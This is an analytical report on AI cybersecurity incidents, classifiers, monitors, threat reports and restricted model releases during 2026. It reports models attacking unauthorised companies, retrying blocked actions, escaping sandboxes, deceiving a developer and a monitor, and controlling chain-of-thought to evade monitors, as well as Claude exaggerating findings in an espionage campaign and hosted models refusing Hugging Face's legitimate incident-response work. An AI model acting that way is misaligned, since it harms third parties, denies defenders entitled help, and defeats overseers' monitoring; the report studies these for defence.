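Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But many of the flagged turns came before the model reached the internet, while it was still attacking its assigned target. The results therefore show that the classifiers detected hacking, but not that they could distinguish permitted targets from unauthorised ones.

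Auto mode comes closer to checking for misbehaviour, because Anthropic designed it to catch actions that the user may not want. It would have caught the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents but denied only 7% of the research model's actions. Anthropic thinks the rate was so low because that run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode has instructions not to block the intended parts of such exercises.

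The run continues after an action is denied, so the model can try again. In a small number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the action, which the filter also blocked. Anthropic saw only simple changes and expects that auto mode would have stopped the attack overall, but it did not test how often the model would eventually get through.

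OpenAI has measured a similar reaction to denials from its own automatic reviewer. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denial in 7.3% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra tried neither. If a model can retry after a denial, the filter's effectiveness therefore depends partly on whether the model chooses to stop.

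As described earlier, Mythos 5's stated reasoning misled the offline monitor, which did much better without it. But hiding the reasoning would have made the monitor less likely to catch the research model. The monitor found nothing suspicious in that model's actions alone, and caught it only because the model had noticed and described the harm it had caused.

OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, too, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable at detecting covert sabotage than monitors that could read its reasoning. A sensible arrangement would be to run one monitor with access to the reasoning and one without, and to investigate when either raises an alarm.

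Even chain-of-thought monitoring may become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to try. In one test of whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for chains of similar length. This shows that Astra has more control over what a monitor reads, although OpenAI saw it evade monitors mainly when told to.

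### Why misuse filters offer only indirect protection

A cyber classifier can stop reckless acts that look like hacking, but much of the misconduct in the incidents did not look like hacking. Mythos 5 spent most of the package incident trying to open an account, and in the AISI test it posed as several people to win a developer's trust. Anthropic excludes bypassing bot protection and social engineering without malware from the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, although its other filters may cover some of this. In Anthropic's simulations, models also tried to leave their sandboxes during ordinary coding work, where a filter for cyberattacks may have little to detect.

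When a user has asked for an attack, every step looks like hacking, so the classifier can't tell which steps go too far. Anthropic leaves both the classifiers and auto mode out of its cyber tests because they would flag too much.

Testers could let a classifier record its decisions without blocking anything, as OpenAI did with its safeguards in one simulated test. This would have helped little in Anthropic's incidents, because the classifier would have raised alerts from the first instructions onwards, giving staff no reason to treat a later alert differently.

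The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's statement, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The statement is probably right, but ExploitGym requires working exploits, which those safeguards restrict, so they might well have prevented much of the benchmark from running too.

OpenAI now treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate risks, each with its own protection. For Astra's public release, it added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. The monitor runs alongside the model and can pause or end a conversation, but harm may occur first. It does not cover one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, and for some requests through another, it can raise an alert but not automatically pause the work.

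This kind of monitor matters most for verified users, who get access to hacking skills that the standard filters block. Some of them will use the model on live systems. If the model then mistakes a neighbouring company's systems for part of the job, the classifier that would have stopped it for an unverified user may not stop it.

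## Safeguards in everyday use

Tests can't show what criminals and spies do with commercial AI models, so the main evidence comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have found, mostly on their own services. In the most serious cases, the safeguards did not stop the model from helping with an attack, and the company banned the users only after they had stolen data.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

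In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

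Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, which included finding weaknesses, writing exploits, testing stolen credentials and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

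Claude's safety training did not prevent the campaign because the operators misled the model about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity. The company spent the next ten days tracing the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations and the authorities, and later improved its cyber classifiers.

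The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, and some of that work was useless. Claude often exaggerated its findings. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic considered these false reports an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators relied mostly on existing open-source hacking tools.

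### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Within a year, criminals and a lone activist were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises the report's main hacking cases.

| Operator | Targets and losses | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Helped at every stage, with a person making each targeting decision |
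| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Data from about 200 clients of one software company; over a terabyte from a technology provider | Nearly all the work in the theft from the software company's clients |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations, with break-ins at an education company and a retailer | Searched for new software flaws around the clock, with over a dozen possible finds in one month |
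| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Ran scouting and attack agents in parallel, some of them unsupervised |
| French-speaking activist working alone | 42 organisations, mainly political; internal access to at least 14 | Developed an exploit, managed other agents and helped build a search engine for stolen personal data |

Some of these attacks are so fast that defenders have little time to respond. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

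None of the operations relied on a technique new to defenders. Anthropic thinks the main change is in cost, since one person can now direct work that used to need a team, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking. It also cautions against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

Anthropic says little about how it detected each operation. In every case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate. But stolen API keys (codes that let software use a model on a customer's account) helped some attackers continue for weeks. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and one ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks.

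Stolen keys expose a serious weakness in safeguards that depend on knowing the customer, because the attacker's activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner, who may have a long record of harmless use. The same problem could affect verified-access programmes, where a stolen account may come with fewer restrictions. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

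All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used Fable or Mythos, the models with its strongest cyber safeguards. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 only became generally available in June, and few organisations had access to Mythos. Attackers also had little reason to deal with stricter filters while the older models did what they needed.

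### What Google and OpenAI have reported

Google's threat reports draw on its incident-response work as well as on Gemini accounts, so they can include attacks that used another company's model. They describe a fairly quick change during 2026. In February, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had become more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

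By May, Google had found what it believed was the first case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A group of criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale against a popular administration tool. It would have let them bypass the second step of a login if they had a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

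Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini. It inferred that they had used some AI model because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The inference is reasonable, but it depended on traces the criminals had left in the code. Investigators could easily miss the use of AI in an attack if the attacker had removed such traces.

The same May report covers misuse by state-linked groups and malware that relied on Gemini. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Malware called PROMPTSPY sent Gemini a description of what was on a victim's phone screen, and the reply determined what the malware tapped next. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps in its app store that contained the malware. Even so, attackers most often used AI for research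 and troubleshooting, as other people do.

*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that by September Google saw both criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) said attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks. The post also promotes a Google security product built on Gemini, so the company has a commercial interest in the warning. But Anthropic's September cases also support the warning, and they include much more detail.

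In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presented case studies of scams, covert influence campaigns and the targeting of individuals, none of them mainly about breaking into a computer network. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign to promote a supposed think tank. The campaign seems to have reached few people before OpenAI banned the accounts.

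Attackers may use OpenAI's models for hacking more often than the published cases suggest. Companies choose which cases to publish, and a company may not recognise an attack if the attacker divides the work between several services and it sees only part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different models at different points in an operation.

### Attacks that nobody counts

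The threat reports are good evidence that safeguards sometimes fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often. That would require knowing how many attacks filters and refusals stopped at the start, and how many attacks nobody detected. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable ones it found and are not typical of misuse, so they may overstate the average attacker's skill. Successful misuse also looks rarer than it is because the reports leave out undetected cases.

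Use of open-weight models is the largest gap. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no provider can read their prompts or ban them. Anthropic found several groups using publicly available software that coordinates agents through an attack. An attacker who pairs such software with an open model may leave evidence only on the victim's systems, where it can be hard to tell whether a person or an AI issued the commands.

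The total number of attacks would be a useful check because counting them does not require knowing which model the attackers used. Martin noted that, by late September, nobody had seen attacks increase the way patches had. This suggests that AI had not yet caused a general surge in attacks, although it may already have made individual attacks faster or more damaging.

### Defenders blocked by the same safeguards

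Safeguards can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found while investigating the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. It needed to reconstruct the attack from a very long log and wanted AI agents to do most of the reading. It first tried frontier models through their makers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

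Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident response. Hugging Face did not name the models in its first account. In a later report, quoted by Fortune, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

Anthropic classes log analysis as benign work that its classifiers should allow. But this log was full of real attack material, which a filter could easily have mistaken for an attack in progress. Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 might not have helped much, since Opus also refused requests from Hugging Face.

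Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Using its own servers also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company, which would not have been possible with a hosted model, however permissive its filters.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that American safeguards had "stymied its defense" against the attack. In its own July account, however, Hugging Face described the refusals as occurring during the forensic analysis and did not report that they delayed cutting off the attackers.

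Hugging Face complained that its own work was subject to safeguards while the attacker followed no usage policy. It did not yet know which model was behind the attack, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The agents were in fact running inside OpenAI with their classifiers deliberately switched off, so no criminal had defeated the safeguards on a public product. The case does show, however, that those safeguards can obstruct a victim during an emergency.

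Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers. It advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model they could run themselves. This advice is sensible for a company with its own servers and AI specialists, but harder for a small company to follow. A commenter on Hugging Face's post asked whether victims with little computing power could do the same, and another replied that four desktop AI machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2.

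Developers have since made some changes that should help defenders, but have not linked these changes to this case. Anthropic loosened its rule on vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists an expansion of the Daybreak verified-access programme on 10 August and an announcement called "Daybreak for Frontline Defenders" on 3 September.

Verified access is probably the better option for most organisations, because it lets the provider relax the filters for defenders without relaxing them for everyone. But a company that applies only once it is under attack may not get approval in time. Even with approval, it would have to send its attack data to an outside provider, which some victims will be unwilling to do.

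### Whether models act recklessly for ordinary users

In the misuse cases above, people chose the targets and the AI helped attack them. The test incidents were different because a model attacked someone its user had never mentioned. Anthropic considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of them there.

This judgement is plausible. Few customers ask a model to spend a day attacking a network, and the public products have filters that would have blocked at least three of Anthropic's four incidents. The threat reports also contain no case of a model choosing an unrelated victim by itself.

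But threat-intelligence teams look mainly for malicious customers, and a reckless agent may be working for someone with an ordinary task. That user might never learn what the agent had done, particularly if the task succeeded. The absence of such cases from the threat reports is therefore weak evidence that they don't occur.

Some related warning signs have appeared outside of hacking tests. The OpenAI agent that tried to break into a package server in May was working on a spreadsheet task during training. OpenAI has also found simulation awareness in a small share of its internal deployment traffic. Such reasoning is usually harmless by itself, but it often preceded the attacks in the tests. Neither finding shows that a model has attacked an outsider while working for a customer.

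OpenAI has added monitors that check whether a model is exceeding its user's instructions, and these could provide better evidence. If developers published how often such monitors raise an alert in public use, and what reviewers found when they investigated, outsiders could begin to estimate how often models exceed their instructions. The figures would still exclude open-weight models and services without such monitors.

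Victims are unlikely to identify reckless AI agents reliably. Some victims in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed the intrusion, and a victim that does notice, as Hugging Face did, may be unable to tell a reckless agent from a criminal.

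## What happened when models were withheld or restricted

Safeguards on a public model fail some of the time, so developers have also limited who can use a model. The best-documented case is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models, which began in April 2026. OpenAI has made similar decisions since then, and the US government also did so for a few weeks in June.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

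When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Anthropic still had to develop safeguards to detect and block its most dangerous outputs. The company also expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to developers who cared less about safety, so it set up Project Glasswing to help defenders fix as much as possible before then.

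The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need tools this capable. The programme's members, about 200 in all, were a very small fraction of that number, although Anthropic had chosen members whose software many others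 rely on.

### What the defenders found and fixed

Some of the flaws Mythos Preview found were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Maintainers have patched both.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and its partners have found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

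Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical severity. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The model was good at finding bugs but tended to overrate their severity, which is a reason to treat headline counts of severe flaws with some caution.

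Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, reproduced the count from Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard in November. The figures cover only open-source software and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
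| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Even if every patch counted by November had fixed a flaw reported by May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

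The real position is probably somewhat better. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some will have been wrong or not worth acting on. But maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Many are volunteers who were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports.

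Companies can patch vulnerabilities faster when they fix their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so some of AI's defensive benefit in those months did not depend on access to Mythos Preview.

### The unauthorised access in April

About two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that people outside the programme had been using Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group that talked in a private Discord channel and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the project.

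Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location with help from information leaked from the AI training company Mercor. According to Bloomberg, the group had used the model continuously and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic has publicly confirmed less than this. A spokesperson quoted in Jungco (2026), *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, said the company was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". In SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson says the breach stayed within that environment and did not affect Anthropic's own systems.

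The reported harm was small, and nobody appears to have copied the model's weights. But if Bloomberg was right that the group still had access, Anthropic had failed to notice or stop it for about two weeks, when only around 50 organisations were supposed to have the model. The weak point was a supplier, and every new partner or vendor adds accounts that somebody could misuse.

### One model in two versions

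On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two have the same underlying model and price. They differ in who may use them and which classifiers are on.

Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for selected biology researchers, who would get the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on both versions for 30 days to look for misuse.

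Anthropic therefore withholds only unfiltered access to a model that anyone can use with filters. In the company's own tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks when nobody was trying to get round them. AISI had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial assessment.

Ordinary users lose little from the split outside the restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* covers the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

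Anthropic's reasons for changing its mind about a public release are harder to assess. On 2 June it said that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards, and neither had any other developer as far as it knew. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the change came, less than three months after the company limited the first Mythos model to a few organisations.

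Work on Fable 5's safeguards may simply have finished that week. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. But neither of the two June announcements includes a measurable threshold for the safeguards, so the decision to launch depended largely on Anthropic's own judgement of when they were good enough.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release on 1 September but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners. The group with access has grown, though. From 6 October, security teams could apply for one of three tiers of access under an expanded Cyber Verification Program, and Glasswing members were due to move into a tier called Specialized Access.

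Mythos models normally require the 30-day records, but some verified security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until a new monitoring system is ready. This may be necessary for organisations with very sensitive data, but it leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong on one of those accounts.

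### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

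The order came after the Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

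On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, the restricted version, again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

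Defenders also lost their tools during those weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes US allies whose cyber capabilities suffered when the models became unavailable. Older models could produce everything in the Amazon report, so there is little public evidence that the suspension denied attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, though the government may have had information it did not share.

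OpenAI accepted a milder restriction at about the same time. When it launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it expected to release the model generally within weeks, which it did. It also said that government approval of access should not become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

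### Verified access for security work

In February 2026, OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosened the safeguards for people who verified their identity. OpenAI argued that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, so defenders should get its best tools early.

In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was extending its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective checks, such as proof of identity, that it could eventually automate. Anthropic had begun by choosing which organisations got access to its model.

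By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General use |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Looser for verified defenders | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Loosest, with stronger checks on users | Authorised penetration testing and similar work |

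OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to be much more skilled. As with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the restricted version differed from the public one mostly in what it would do or was allowed to do.

Later versions were also more capable. In August, OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers to its Daybreak programme and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same set-up, and found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity.

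OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in the Red tier. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes this to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore become more alike in how they give access to their models. OpenAI now picks the first users of its strongest security model, and Anthropic takes applications.

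OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also presents the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which identity checks alone can't ensure.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra more because of how the model behaved than because of who might use it. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

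These are close to the faults that the summer's incidents had exposed, so the tests seem to have covered the right problems. Acting on the tests also had a downside for OpenAI, which says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, only about a month after the planned release date of its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, which suggests that OpenAI had improved the behaviour. There is no matching score for GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside the company can say by how much.

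Deciding not to release a model also doesn't end the risk from it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was never meant for release.

### The withheld cryptographic findings

In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of findings that their models produced. On 5 December 2026 they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are not publishing their methods or naming the algorithms.

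The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Even so, both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks.

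Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). But the agency saw no immediate threat.

Holding back the details gives organisations time to change their systems. But with no algorithm named, most of them can't tell which systems are affected, and the practical advice for everyone is to move to the newer standards sooner. It is also unclear how long the details will stay secret. Two companies reached such results independently, so a third with a similar model might do the same, and it would know from the announcement that there is something to find.

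### How much time restraint buys

A restriction helps defenders only until someone else offers the same ability without it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the first model comparable to Mythos Preview, to the public in late April, little more than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. However, attackers still had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Open-weight models are the more important comparison because users can remove their safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026), Epoch AI put the lag at the upper end of AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, fits both estimates. It came about five months after Mythos 5, which it roughly matched on some of AISI's ranges, and seven months after Mythos Preview.

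In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. At least one open-weight developer had one after about five months.

Six or seven months is long enough for the normal process of fixing a flaw. By convention, researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so publication comes at most about four and a half months after discovery. In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average probably reflects the easiest and best-staffed cases.

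The dashboard is less encouraging. Most of the flaws reported by May still had no known patch in November, when an open-weight model of similar ability became available. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported to maintainers only 5,087, or about 13%, of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found. Many of the rest may be minor or false alarms, but anyone with a capable open model could now look for the same flaws.

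A patch protects users only once they install it, which Anthropic notes often takes a long time. The head start was probably enough for companies such as Mozilla, which could find and fix flaws in their own products. It was too short for much of the open-source software that other products depend on.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs to pick up some of its abilities, can shorten the lead further. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude, which is why one of Fable 5's classifiers looks for them. Restricting a model makes distillation harder because fewer customers can collect its outputs, but Fable 5 gave the public most of the restricted model's abilities.

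Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

None of these figures measures how many attacks restraint prevented. By late September nobody had seen a surge in attacks to match the surge in patches. This is what one would expect if the restrictions had worked, but also if the filters on public models were mainly responsible, or if criminals were slow to adopt new tools or were managing well enough with old ones. Anthropic didn't put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026, so we have no comparison with which to tell these explanations apart.

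Failures may be easier to measure, because Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger of coded entries that establish when each flaw was found without revealing the flaw. The company publishes the details later. If attackers turn out to have used one of these flaws before it was patched, the ledger will show roughly how long defenders had known about it.

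## Whether withholding a model is a sufficient control

Developers of cyber-capable models and the people who defend against them disagree about how much restricting a release can achieve. Some want developers to withhold a dangerous model until it is safe enough. Others think that secrecy mainly hurts defenders, or that the greater danger is what companies do with a model before outsiders can use it.

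### Holding a model back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back "when something looks wrong". The case for doing so is strong because a company that waits too long can still release the model later, but one that releases it too early can't undo the attacks that follow or recall published weights. Waiting also makes sense while safeguards remain weak, and AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested. Better misuse filters would not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of the model's own behaviour.

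This position needs a standard for "safe enough", and so far developers have mostly set their own. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, for example, gave no measurable threshold for its safeguards. Amodei has since proposed taking part of the decision away from companies. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wants government agencies or licensed outside bodies to test frontier models, and the government to be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk.

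Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a compromise in which defenders got the model first and the public later got a filtered version of its successor. The best argument for giving defenders a head start is that one fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it, so a few hundred well-chosen organisations can protect far more people than their own customers. The developer also has to wait only until defenders have fixed the worst flaws, rather than until safeguards are perfect. But how long that takes depends on software maintainers whom the developer doesn't control.

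### Broad access for defenders

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, drew the opposite lesson from the attack on his company. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, he said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

The summer's incidents support him in one important respect, which is that a developer choosing which defenders to help has to guess who will need it. The victims were hard to predict. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of the company's name. No list of critical organisations would have included the volunteer developer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the commercial models it turned to refused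 much of what it asked them to do.

OpenAI made a related argument when it disclosed the attack. Axios reports that OpenAI believes advanced models can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, understand how an attacker might combine them, and fix them at machine speed.

Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in openness. Delangue does not say in the quoted statement whether he wants every defender to have the weights of the strongest models or only access to them through their makers' servers.

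Safeguards stay in place only when people use a model through a hosted service, and the current safeguards block nearly all exploit-writing by unverified defenders. Helping every defender would therefore mean either verifying a very large number of people or loosening filters that also hinder criminals.

### Containment as the real issue

Many security practitioners think the argument about release focuses on the wrong issue. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, Ross McKerchar treats both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents as failures of containment. Anthropic's models got into real companies through weak passwords, reused credentials, an exposed debugging page and services that required no login. The controls that stop a human attacker from using these would also have stopped the models.

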